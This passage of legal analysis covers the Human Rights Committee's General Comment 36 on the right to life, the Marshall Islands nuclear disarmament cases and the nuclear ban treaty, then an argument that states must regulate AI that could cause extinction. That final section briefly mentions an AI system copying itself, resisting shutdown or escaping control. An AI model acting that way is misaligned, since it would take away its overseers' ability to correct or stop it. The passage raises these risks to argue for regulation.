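The Human Rights Committee describes weapons of mass destruction, "in particular nuclear weapons", as indiscriminate in effect and of a nature to destroy human life on a catastrophic scale. This description covers the whole class, regardless of yield or target, so it applies even to a small nuclear weapon fired at a warship, whatever that particular strike would do. Shahabuddeen similarly judged nuclear weapons by what they can do in the ordinary course of warfare, but he defended this approach at length, while the Committee did not explain it.

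Clark points out that "incompatible" is stronger than the Court's phrase "scarcely reconcilable". The Committee also made no exception for a state whose survival is at stake. Paragraph 67 would give a government only a weak basis for claiming one. There the Committee says that an emergency threatening the life of the nation may be relevant to whether a killing is arbitrary. But in paragraph 66 it stated in general terms that the threat or use of these weapons is incompatible with the right to life, without asking whether the killing is arbitrary.

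A state's threat can violate the right to life under Article 6 even if nobody dies as a result. In paragraph 7, the Committee extends states' obligations to reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations.

The statement that threat or use "may amount to a crime under international law" is less definite. Clark asks whether "may" means that only some cases are crimes or that the law has not yet developed far enough. He also asks whether the Committee had individuals or states in mind. The drafting record supports both explanations of "may". Shany thought some uses would be crimes against humanity, war crimes or genocide and others would not. Politi thought customary law had not entirely settled whether using nuclear weapons was a war crime or a crime against humanity, though he was confident about chemical and biological weapons. A prosecutor would have to prove an existing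 crime, and paragraph 66 does not make that easier.

### The duties not to develop or stockpile

The Court answered a question about the threat and use of nuclear weapons. The Committee went further and told states not to develop, produce, test, acquire, stockpile, sell or transfer weapons of mass destruction, to destroy their stockpiles, and to keep the weapons away from non-state actors. Clark observes that much of this list matches the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and that the nuclear powers have not accepted a duty to destroy their stockpiles.

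The list ends "all in accordance with their international obligations". This qualifier could mean that each state has only the duties it has already accepted in weapons treaties, or it could describe how states should carry out duties that the Covenant itself imposes. The endnote cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1996 test-ban treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

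France, for example, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not to the ban treaty. Paragraph 66 does not require France to destroy its arsenal if a state has only the duties it has accepted, but France must disarm if the Covenant itself imposes that duty.

The narrower reading is more plausible. Salvioli had told the members that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let nuclear-armed states keep their weapons, and the Committee never explained how the Covenant could have removed that permission. The narrower reading also helps explain the duty to protect against accidental use, which Clark finds strange. That duty makes sense for states that may still keep their weapons, since a state that had destroyed them all could not use one by accident.

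On this reading the list still has some legal effect. Nearly all states have joined the biological and chemical weapons conventions, so they have a duty to destroy those weapons. A state that broke such a treaty would also risk violating the Covenant, and it would have to answer to a human rights body as well as to other governments. The nuclear ban treaty entered into force in January 2021, after the Committee adopted the comment. Its members now have a treaty obligation matching almost every item on the list, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

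The Committee then tells states to respect their obligations to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith. In 2016, Olivier de Frouville had asked for the paragraph to reflect the Court's finding that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion, but the final text leaves out those words. The omission may be shorthand, since the endnote cites the 1996 opinion, but paragraph 66 is weaker evidence than the Court's reply F that states have a duty to reach a result.

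The last duty is to compensate people harmed by the use or testing of these weapons. The Committee based it on its 2015 review of France, where it noted that about 98.3 per cent of claims over French tests in the Pacific had failed. Unlike the rest of paragraph 66, this duty concerns injuries that have already happened, and it has the clearest basis in the Committee's earlier work.

### The right to life during a war

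In paragraph 25 of its opinion, the Court made humanitarian law the test of which wartime killings are arbitrary. The Committee describes the relationship differently in paragraph 64 of the general comment, calling human rights law and humanitarian law "complementary, not mutually exclusive". It says that lethal force that complies with humanitarian law is "in general" not arbitrary, and that practices that break that law and endanger civilians, such as indiscriminate attacks, also violate Article 6.

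Canada and Britain objected that humanitarian law was the *lex specialis*, the more specific law, and that the Committee should not also impose human rights law. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018), Shany replied that the Committee read the 1996 opinion differently, because the status of humanitarian law did not make Article 6 inapplicable. He was right on that point, since the Court had said that the Covenant continues to apply in war.

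With the words "in general", the Committee goes a little further than the Court did. Andreas Zimmermann, a Committee member, found it hard to imagine a killing in an armed conflict that complied with humanitarian law and was still arbitrary. Shany's one clear example was a war that was itself illegal. So the Committee says in paragraph 70 that a state engaged in aggression violates Article 6 if people die as a result. An aggressor could therefore violate the right to life even if its soldiers obeyed every rule about targets and weapons.

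Several governments resisted this. Canada proposed deleting the paragraph, Britain and the United States said the Committee was exceeding its mandate, and France complained that the draft left out self-defence. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018), Shany answered that the Committee did not intend to judge questions of war and peace. It was interpreting the Covenant in the light of other international law, as the general rules on treaties require. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but to decide whether deaths in a war violated Article 6 on this ground, the Committee would still have to decide first who the aggressor was.

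Paragraphs 64 and 66 are also hard to reconcile. Suppose a state defending itself sinks a warship far out at sea with a low-yield nuclear weapon, and humanitarian law permits the strike. Under paragraph 64 the crew's deaths would normally not be arbitrary, but under paragraph 66 the strike is incompatible with the right to life. The two paragraphs are consistent only if no nuclear attack can ever comply with humanitarian law. The Court had said it could not reach that conclusion with certainty, and the Committee offered no argument for it. A government accused of violating paragraph 66 would probably challenge the paragraph on this point first.

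### People outside a state's territory

Most victims of a nuclear attack would live in a country that the attacker does not control. Paragraph 66 would do little to protect them if a state's duties under the Covenant covered only people in its own territory. In Article 2, each state promises to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States argues that a person must meet both conditions. On that view, the Covenant does not protect the inhabitants of a foreign city from an American missile.

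The Committee treats the conditions as alternatives. In paragraph 63, it says a state must protect everyone over whose enjoyment of the right to life it has power or effective control. This includes people abroad whose right to life is affected by the state's "military or other activities" in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

Several European governments thought this went too far. Austria and the Netherlands asked the Committee to keep to the standards of the European Court of Human Rights. France and Norway said the draft was broader than that court's case law. Germany worried about treating a state's impact on people as a basis for jurisdiction over them. Canada wanted the Committee to defer more to the sovereignty of the state where the harm occurs. Shany replied that the Committee's approach was somewhat broader, and that it had already applied the Covenant to drones and wiretapping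 that affected people abroad.

The dispute matters for nuclear weapons because of the 2001 *Banković* case, which Zimmermann mentioned in the debate. The European Court rejected a complaint about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because bombing people from the air did not bring them within the attackers' jurisdiction. Victims of a missile launched from another continent would have an even harder case. Shany had proposed requiring power over the person, but Zimmermann and Christof Heyns persuaded the Committee to keep the wording about power over the person's enjoyment of the right to life. Somebody who can kill a city's inhabitants by firing a missile has that kind of power.

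The Committee has a good reason for its interpretation, since otherwise a state could do to foreigners what it may not do to its own people. But the text of Article 2 poses a problem, because it joins the two conditions with "and". At least seven governments have recorded objections or reservations, so nobody can claim that all the states that joined the Covenant agree with paragraph 63.

### Threats from private persons and companies

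The second sentence of Article 6 requires the law to protect the right to life. In paragraph 18, the Committee reads this as a duty to adopt laws or other measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and entities.

The draft that members discussed on 12 July 2016 referred to "all possible threats". Victor Rodríguez Rescia asked whether states would then have to take measures against childhood diseases. Iwasawa proposed deleting the reference to private persons and entities. Shany kept it because the sentence would otherwise be rather abstract, and he said the word "appropriate" showed that the obligation was not absolute. The final wording narrowed the threats to foreseeable ones and kept the reference to private persons and entities.

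Paragraph 21 requires governments to exercise due diligence, which means making a reasonable effort rather than guaranteeing a result, through measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them. The examples include criminals and armed groups, but also ordinary businesses such as private hospitals and transport companies, which states must supervise continuously. A government can therefore violate Article 6 over a death that a company caused, even though the company's conduct is not legally the state's own. Paragraph 22 extends this duty to cover company activities that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people in other countries.

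The Committee does not say how likely a danger must be to count as reasonably foreseeable, or whether the victims must be identifiable. Its endnotes cite *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which the European Court asked whether the police knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. A danger to a whole population does not fit that test well. The Committee also cites *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, about a methane explosion that killed people living beside a rubbish tip. The authorities had to protect everyone near the tip, without knowing who would die.

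The Committee addresses dangers of this more general kind mainly in paragraph 26. It says that states "should" deal with conditions in society that threaten life, including industrial accidents, and make contingency plans for disasters such as earthquakes, radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks. "Should" is softer than the "must" in paragraph 21. In paragraph 16, the Committee also says that the law must set out procedures for activities that may lead to deaths, with effective institutional safeguards. Its example is the testing or other administration of new drugs, which society permits because it expects a benefit.

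In 2019 the Committee applied the duty to a risk created by private businesses. In *Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay*, large farms had sprayed pesticides near a farming community, where one man had died and others had fallen ill. The Committee found that Paraguay had violated the right to life by failing to control the spraying adequately, even though the government had not sprayed the pesticides itself and nobody accused the farmers of intending to kill. The danger was familiar and local, though, and people had already been hurt when the complaint was made.

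### Future generations and the environment

In paragraph 62 the Committee names damage to the environment, climate change and unsustainable development among the gravest dangers to the right to life, for people alive now and for "future generations". It says states should set environmental standards, assess the impact of projects, consult other states about activities that may significantly affect the environment, and pay due regard to the precautionary approach. The members argued over that last phrase. UN Geneva reported that some states accused the Committee of adding new obligations from human rights law to environmental law.

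The Committee goes less far than Judge Weeramantry, who wrote in 1996 that future generations already had rights. It mentions them only in connection with the environment, when it describes the danger, and not in paragraph 66, which covers weapons that could prevent there being any future generations. It does not say that people who do not yet exist hold rights under the Covenant or that anybody may complain on their behalf.

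The duties to assess and consult matter for other technologies mainly because they apply before any harm has occurred. A government that must study the effects of a dam before approving it could study other dangerous projects in the same way. But paragraph 62 does not require this, so an argument for requiring it would have to rest on the general duty to protect life from foreseeable threats.

### New and autonomous weapons

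Paragraph 65 is the only part of General Comment 36 that deals with machines making decisions. It begins by requiring states that study, develop, buy, sell or use weapons of any kind to "always consider their impact on the right to life". The Committee based this duty partly on a 1977 treaty rule that requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful.

In an early draft of the passage on autonomous weapons, the Committee warned that developing military robots able to kill without human compassion or judgment posed hard legal and ethical problems (UN Geneva, 2016). Members also wanted the passage to cover peacetime. Shany mentioned that a robot in Dallas had just delivered the bomb that killed a man who had murdered five police officers, allegedly the first such use outside a war.

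The main debate took place on 3 April 2018 and appears in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018). Some states had said that new weapons were a matter for humanitarian law, not for the Committee. Shany answered that the Committee was concerned with weapons that affected the right to life. But he thought it more prudent to speak only about putting the systems into operation, not developing them. Ahmed Fathalla wanted to keep development in the text because new weapons were even more likely to threaten life than existing ones.

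Iwasawa and de Frouville were reluctant to recommend any restriction. Iwasawa said that general comments should codify what the Committee had already decided, and it had no cases on autonomous weapons. De Frouville thought that a weapon operating without significant human intervention, and with incalculable consequences, would be incompatible with Article 6, but he did not think the Committee knew enough about the subject to go into detail. Heyns answered that a warning without guidance would leave the issue unresolved, and that the comment had to remain relevant for ten or twenty years.

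Shany opposed a complete ban. He said that machines lack compassion, but that they also lack the fear and hatred that lead some soldiers to commit war crimes, and that they can be more precise than traditional weapons. The members eventually agreed on a sentence that puts the burden of proof on the state. Autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgment "should not be developed and put into operation" unless their use has been shown to comply with Article 6 and other relevant law.

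This reverses the *Lotus* dictum, under which a state is free to act until somebody proves a prohibition. Here the state needs to show beforehand that the weapon can be used lawfully. But the requirement is weaker than it sounds. Sarah Cleveland had proposed "must not", and Shany explained that if the Committee chose "must" it would have to drop the reference to development, so the members settled for "should". The draft they discussed said "developed or put into operation", while the published text says "developed and put into operation". A government could argue from the word "and" that the Committee objects to developing such a system only if somebody also puts it into operation.

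The Committee also considered only a limited set of dangers. Its members discussed compassion, precision, war crimes and legal responsibility. De Frouville's remark about incalculable consequences comes closest to the idea of a system that nobody can control, but it does not appear in the final text. Paragraph 65 covers weapons and methods of warfare, so it does not apply to an AI system built for ordinary business use, however capable that system might be.

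### The Committee's authority and the paragraph's reception

The United States made the broadest objection. In a submission quoted by Clark, it said the parties to the Covenant had never given the Committee authority to "fashion or otherwise determine their treaty obligations". It argued that if the Committee saw gaps in the treaty, states should amend it, and each state could then decide whether to accept the new duties.

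Clark answers that an interpretation by the body that supervises a treaty must have some significance, and that the Committee can measure states' reports against its general comments. Both points are true, but neither shows that any particular interpretation is correct. The American objection is strong against the parts of the comment that have little basis in the Covenant's text or in earlier decisions, and the Committee's members said that the passage on autonomous weapons was new. The objection is weaker against the duty to protect life from private threats, which is based on the words "protected by law" and on earlier decisions by human rights courts and the Committee.

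Supporters of disarmament welcomed paragraph 66 and immediately began citing it. Ware presented it as a warning that the threat or use of nuclear weapons violates the right to life. At a December 2018 meeting whose proceedings the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy published, another speaker called the paragraph "very welcome, but somewhat mysterious", because little had changed in practice since 1984 and there were now fewer nuclear weapons. Part of the explanation is that the law had changed. Since 1984, the Court had given its opinion, states had banned chemical weapons, and 122 governments had voted to adopt the nuclear ban treaty.

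The Committee can raise nuclear policy when it reviews a state's regular report, as it did in 2015 with France's compensation for victims of its nuclear tests. Individuals cannot bring complaints against Britain or the United States, because neither has accepted that procedure. States can bring complaints against each other if both have agreed to it. Fifty states had agreed by the end of 2018, but none had ever brought a complaint this way. China has not ratified the Covenant, so none of these procedures applies to it.

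## The Marshall Islands cases and the nuclear ban treaty

All fourteen judges agreed in 1996 that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. But an advisory opinion is not binding, so a state that wanted to enforce this duty had to sue a nuclear power in an ordinary case. On 24 April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed separate applications against all nine states that it said had nuclear weapons.

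The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands from 1946 to 1958, while it administered the islands as a UN trust territory. Alvarez-Jimenez's *The International Law Gaze* quotes the Marshall Islands' statement to the Court that 67 tests vaporized several islands and left others uninhabitable. The country asked the Court to declare that the nuclear powers were breaking the duty to negotiate and to order them to comply within a year, but it did not ask for compensation.

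### Why only three of the nine cases went forward

The Court can decide a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. A state can accept in advance by filing a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, which covers disputes with other states that have done the same. Britain, India and Pakistan had filed such declarations, and the Marshall Islands had filed its own exactly a year before it sued.

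The United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea had no declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction that the Marshall Islands could use. The Marshall Islands invited each of them to accept jurisdiction for its case alone, but none did, so the Court never put those six cases on its list. The United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, avoided being sued by doing nothing. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are, could do the same if another state tried to sue them over AI.

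The British case was the strongest of the three because Britain, like the Marshall Islands, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Marshall Islands argued that Britain had violated Article VI by opposing other states' efforts to start negotiations and by modernizing its weapons to keep them indefinitely. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands had to show that customary international law imposes the same duty on them.

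Britain raised five preliminary objections, including that the Court could not judge Britain without the other nuclear powers present and that a judgment would have no practical effect. The Court ruled only on the objection that there was no dispute between Britain and the Marshall Islands.

### The awareness test

The International Court of Justice exists to settle disputes, so it has no jurisdiction without one. In its judgment of 5 October 2016 in the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*, the majority began with the usual definition, under which two states have a dispute if they hold "clearly opposite views" about whether one of them has met an obligation. In paragraph 41, the majority added that the evidence must show that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant opposed its views. The respondent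 generally had to meet this test before the applicant sued.

The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-armed states to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament. The majority read this as encouragement to those states, because it did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, the Marshall Islands said that nuclear-armed states were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations" to negotiate.

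The majority found the Nayarit speech insufficient as well. Britain had not attended, the conference was about the effects of nuclear weapons, not negotiations, and the speaker had not said what Britain in particular had done wrong. The speech therefore did not call for a British reply, and Britain's silence did not show that it disagreed.

The Marshall Islands also pointed to votes in the General Assembly. In December 2013 it had supported a resolution calling for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, and Britain had voted against it. The judges answered that such resolutions contain many different statements, so a vote against a resolution does not reveal a state's position on each statement. They also said the lawsuit could not create the dispute, because the respondent would then have no chance to react to the complaint before the case began.

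That last concern is reasonable. The Marshall Islands admitted that it had never raised the matter with Britain directly, although senior British officials had visited the islands. A diplomatic letter naming Britain and describing its conduct would probably have been enough.

The judges split eight to eight on whether there was a dispute with Britain, and President Ronny Abraham used his casting vote to uphold the British objection. The International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the objection to jurisdiction raised by India* (2016) and *The Court upholds the objection to jurisdiction raised by Pakistan* (2016) record that the Court dismissed the other two cases on the same ground by nine votes to seven. The counts differed because Vice-President Yusuf voted to uphold India's and Pakistan's objections but not Britain's. He thought that a dispute with Britain had begun to form, partly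 because Britain and the Marshall Islands were parties to the same treaty.

### The dissenters' criticism

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford* points out that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever before rejected an entire case for lack of a dispute. Earlier judges had set a low threshold and looked only for a conflict of legal views. The majority relied heavily on a judgment between Nicaragua and Colombia, which the Court delivered the day after the British hearings ended. Crawford wrote that the judges in that case had noted that Colombia knew about the disagreement, but had not said that a dispute required such knowledge.

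The *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde* likewise called the requirement formalistic and alien to the Court's case law. The *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, who was in the majority, agreed that no dispute existed but favored less emphasis on what the respondent knew.

The majority also said that an applicant need not notify the respondent before suing. Yusuf, in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, found this contradictory and asked how a state could become aware of a claim without some notice. He added that the test invited applicants to file the same case twice, since the first lawsuit would make the respondent aware of the complaint. The Court had often overlooked defects that an applicant could cure by filing again. In 2008, for example, it let Croatia's genocide case proceed although Serbia had not been a UN member when Croatia filed it.

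Refiling against Britain is no longer a realistic option. In February 2017 it changed its declaration to exclude cases about nuclear weapons or nuclear disarmament, unless the other four nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also accept jurisdiction and take part.

Robinson (2016), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson*, argued that Britain met the majority's test anyway. Governments follow what others say about them, and he thought it safe to assume that the Nayarit speech was on a desk in the British foreign ministry by the next day. Crawford cited an earlier speech that the Marshall Islands gave in 2010 with Britain present. That speech is weaker evidence, because the speaker complained of "a small few" treaty members that seemed determined to break the rules by testing or assembling nuclear weapons, which sounds more like a complaint about countries trying to get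 the bomb than about Britain.

In the cases against India and Pakistan, the Court found no proof that either country was, or must have been, aware of the accusation, even though both were at Nayarit, as Crawford noted. Britain's absence from Nayarit therefore cannot have decided the matter. In practice the majority required the Marshall Islands to have accused each country individually and to have described what it was doing wrong. This is stricter than requiring a state to know that another state thinks it is breaking the law, and the dissenters were right that earlier cases did not support it.

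Alvarez-Jimenez concluded that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States". Of the eight judges who voted for Britain, six were nationals of nuclear-armed states and the other two came from Japan and Italy, which rely on American nuclear protection. None of the eight dissenters came from a nuclear-armed state. This pattern makes the suspicion understandable but does not prove it, because judges from powerful states may have shared a stricter view of when a court should intervene.

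### The question the Court never reached

The Court dismissed the cases at this stage, so it did not decide whether Britain had negotiated in good faith, whether modernizing an arsenal violates Article VI, or whether the duty to negotiate binds states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The judgment did not weaken the 1996 finding on disarmament or make it enforceable.

Even if the Court had found a dispute, the Marshall Islands would have faced a difficult objection, because the Court may not decide a case if it must first rule on the legal position of an absent state. According to The Wire's report on the Indian case, Judge Tomka thought that there was a dispute but that this rule prevented the Court from proceeding, because the other nuclear powers were absent. In the British case, he therefore voted that a dispute existed but joined the majority in finding that the case could not proceed,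 which made the second vote nine to seven.

Crawford accepted that no state can negotiate alone and that the Court could not order absent states to negotiate. But he thought a state could still break its duty through its own conduct, and that the judges should have examined this at a full hearing. A state that refuses to attend talks, for instance, makes that choice itself, whatever other states do. Robinson's account of the facts included a possible example from 2012, when Britain declined to support a UN working group on disarmament or anything the group might produce. Britain defended this by saying it preferred to disarm step by step through existing institutions.

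A government that wanted to sue another over dangerous AI could avoid the first mistake by sending a specific written complaint. The absence of other countries from the case would be harder to deal with if the government claimed that several countries were racing one another and had failed to agree on limits.

### What the ban treaty prohibits

States that wanted a ban had already begun pursuing one without the nuclear powers. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, which built support for a new treaty. The Nayarit conference was the second of these. In October 2016, three weeks after the Court's judgments, a committee of the General Assembly voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to open negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against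 it and Singapore abstained.

Under Article 1, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to:

- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons
- transfer them to anyone or receive them
- use them or threaten to use them
- help or encourage anyone to do these things, or seek such help
- allow another state to station nuclear weapons on its territory

In 1996 the Court found only partial restrictions in treaty law, limited to particular regions, activities or promises. The new treaty bans nuclear weapons comprehensively for its parties. It also settles for them the question the Court left open in reply E, because "never under any circumstances" includes a war in which the state's survival is at stake, and Article 16 forbids reservations.

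A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but withdrawal takes twelve months, and a state at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. A government facing invasion could not lawfully leave in time to use a nuclear weapon, so the withdrawal clause does not bring back an exception for survival.

Most of the parties had little to give up because they had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many belonged to regional nuclear-free zones. The ban treaty also forbids parties to assist or host nuclear forces, and requires them to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing. A nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to a plan with deadlines for eliminating its arsenal, but none has done so.

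### Why the treaty has not produced a customary ban

By September 2026, 75 states were parties to the ban treaty, and another 26 had signed but not ratified it. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists all nine nuclear-armed states, as well as the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, among those that have not joined.

The ban treaty could bind states that have not joined it only if its prohibition became customary international law, and it has not produced the state practice or *opinio juris* that custom requires. The nuclear powers keep their weapons ready for use, and their allies plan their defence around them. In 1996 the Court said that continued reliance on deterrence stood in the way of a customary ban, and the same states still rely on it. On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that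 they would never join it and would not accept that it contributed to custom.

This conclusion holds even if every state counts equally and the nuclear powers have no veto, which Judge Shahabuddeen had good reason to deny them. The 75 parties are fewer than half of the 197 states entitled to join. Their conduct is also weak evidence of custom, because a state without nuclear weapons may simply be keeping a treaty promise. If a customary ban did emerge, the nuclear powers would argue that they had objected from the beginning. International lawyers generally accept that a new customary rule does not bind a state that persistently objected while it was forming.

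### Disarmament at the end of 2026

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review progress, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without one. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed to adopt one, and that states last agreed on a document in 2010.

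The conference president, Do Hung Viet, offered four versions of a text (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). The main obstacle was a paragraph about Iran's failure to comply with the treaty (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). When Viet proposed that states at least agree on how to improve the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

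An agreement would have changed little. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the draft "very modest", since its main purpose was to reaffirm support for the treaty and decisions from 1995, 2000 and 2010. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the lack of consensus on the American demand for references to Iran, but also criticizes the five recognized nuclear powers for refusing to compromise. With so many states sharing the blame, it would be hard to prove in court that any one of them had broken the duty to negotiate.

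Democracy Now! reports that the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, expired in February 2026.

The ban treaty's own first review conference opened in New York on 30 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that nuclear risks were rising and urged the remaining states to ratify, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). The parties reached consensus on 4 December, adopting a political declaration and nine decisions and agreeing to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They postponed creating a trust fund to pay for this help.

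### What the 1996 opinion changed

The opinion has arguably had no effect on what the nuclear powers do. In December 1996 the General Assembly called on all states to begin negotiating a nuclear weapons convention the following year, and it made similar requests annually. No such negotiations with the nuclear powers have taken place. Thirty years after the opinion, all five recognized nuclear powers still have their weapons. The British government told Parliament that replacing its nuclear submarines was consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

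Some arsenals did shrink. Robinson quotes a 2015 British report saying that Britain had cut its nuclear forces by well over half since their Cold War peak and had dismantled its air-delivered weapons since 1998. But the Cold War peak came before the Court's opinion, and the report describes the reductions as part of Britain's step-by-step policy. It does not suggest that Britain made them because of the Court.

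The best evidence that the opinion affected the nuclear powers is the "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals that they gave at the 2000 review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* presents this undertaking as a reflection of the Court's conclusion, and the wording is close. However, Article VI already committed these states to pursue disarmament, and they have not carried out the undertaking, so at most the opinion influenced what they said.

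The opinion had a clearer influence on states without nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will records that in 2002 the General Assembly endorsed the Court's disarmament finding by 161 votes to 4, with one abstention. A Peace and Health Blog post for the opinion's thirtieth anniversary claims that the ban treaty resulted from both the gap the Court had found and the duty to negotiate. The treaty's preamble supports part of this claim. It repeats the Court's reply on disarmament almost word for word. It also adapts the first sentence of reply E, replacing the Court's "generally" with the statement that "any use" of nuclear weapons would be contrary to the law of armed conflict.

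The borrowed wording shows that the drafters used the opinion, but not that the treaty depended on it. The General Assembly had been calling for a nuclear disarmament convention since 1954. The campaign that succeeded began only after the nuclear powers rejected negotiations on such a convention in 2010, and it drew much of its support from the conferences on humanitarian impact. The opinion probably made the treaty easier to justify and helped determine its content, but the treaty came about when it did because of frustration with the nuclear powers.

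The Human Rights Committee also discussed the opinion while drafting General Comment 36. Like the ban treaty, the comment adopts the parts of the opinion that favoured disarmament and leaves out the Court's uncertainty about whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

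## The argument that states must already regulate AI that could cause extinction

None of the nuclear texts contains a rule on civilian AI, so a government that lets a company build a dangerous system could be breaking the law only if a more general duty applies. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether it would.

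### From a non-zero risk to a duty to regulate

The argument has four steps:

1. AI has some chance, of unknown size, of causing human extinction.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and under it scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting against a serious or irreversible danger.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including those that companies create, and precaution extends this duty to grave but uncertain threats.
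4. States must therefore regulate AI without waiting for proof that it is dangerous.

The case for the risk rests on two unsolved technical problems. The control problem is how to stop or correct a system that is more intelligent than people and might copy itself or resist being shut down. The alignment problem is how to give the system goals that match what people want. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers working on language AI thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They do not claim that extinction is likely, and they write that most experts who warn of it say only that nobody can rule it out.

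Scientists agree about some technological dangers, accept others as possible without knowing how likely they are, and disagree about whether others exist. The three professors put extinction from AI in the last group. That makes their case harder to make, because a government could reply that it is siding with the experts who see no danger.

In the argument, the right to life turns a principle about uncertainty into a duty owed to people. It also offers somewhere to enforce that duty, since several international courts and committees already hear human rights complaints. The professors acknowledge that human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the duty falls on the states that host them. Judging by European cases on dangerous activities, a state would have to keep assessing the risk, pass laws on licensing, security and supervision, and prosecute people responsible for deaths.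 The professors leave the content of any AI rules to later work.

They do not cite the 1996 opinion. They rely heavily on General Comment 36, but only on its passages about foreseeable threats, private actors, people abroad and the environment, not on paragraph 66, which deals with weapons of mass destruction. The closest they come to the nuclear cases is Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent, written when New Zealand tried to reopen its case over French nuclear tests. He thought that a state whose activity might cause irreversible damage should have to show that the activity is safe, because that state holds most of the information.

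It makes sense that the article leaves out paragraph 66 of General Comment 36, since a commercial AI system is not a weapon. But it also leaves out the 1996 opinion, which would have given it a useful argument. A few months after the article appeared, the Court relied on paragraph 29 of that opinion, about the environment of other states, when it advised on climate change.

### Why "non-zero" is too low a threshold

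Almost anything has a non-zero chance of ending in catastrophe. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists had to examine fears that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If every such possibility triggered a duty to regulate, the duty would cover all of science, and governments would have no guidance on where to start.

The legal authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite require stronger evidence of risk. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Union's top court, in a case about electronic cigarettes, referred to "serious scientific information" about potential risks to health.

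AI probably meets both standards. Leading researchers have described in some detail how a system could escape control, and many of them take the possibility seriously. The argument is therefore better if it starts from a plausible danger that qualified scientists have explained. This premise excludes the black hole, which physicists examined and dismissed, and the later steps don't need a broader one.

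### The disputed status of the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. It states that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Treaties on climate, fish stocks, biodiversity and chemicals contain similar wording. Some states prefer to call it the precautionary "approach", which sounds less binding.

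Druzin and colleagues have respectable support for calling precaution a general principle. They quote a leading textbook on environmental law, which finds wide backing for precaution across many subjects, and the tribunal's 2011 opinion, which saw a "trend" towards making it part of customary law. But a trend implies that precaution was not yet custom. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, in a dispute over genetically modified crops, could find no authoritative international decision that recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary law. A year later the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argued that precaution does oblige states to act, wrote that in general international law it applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite both in their footnotes but do not really answer them.

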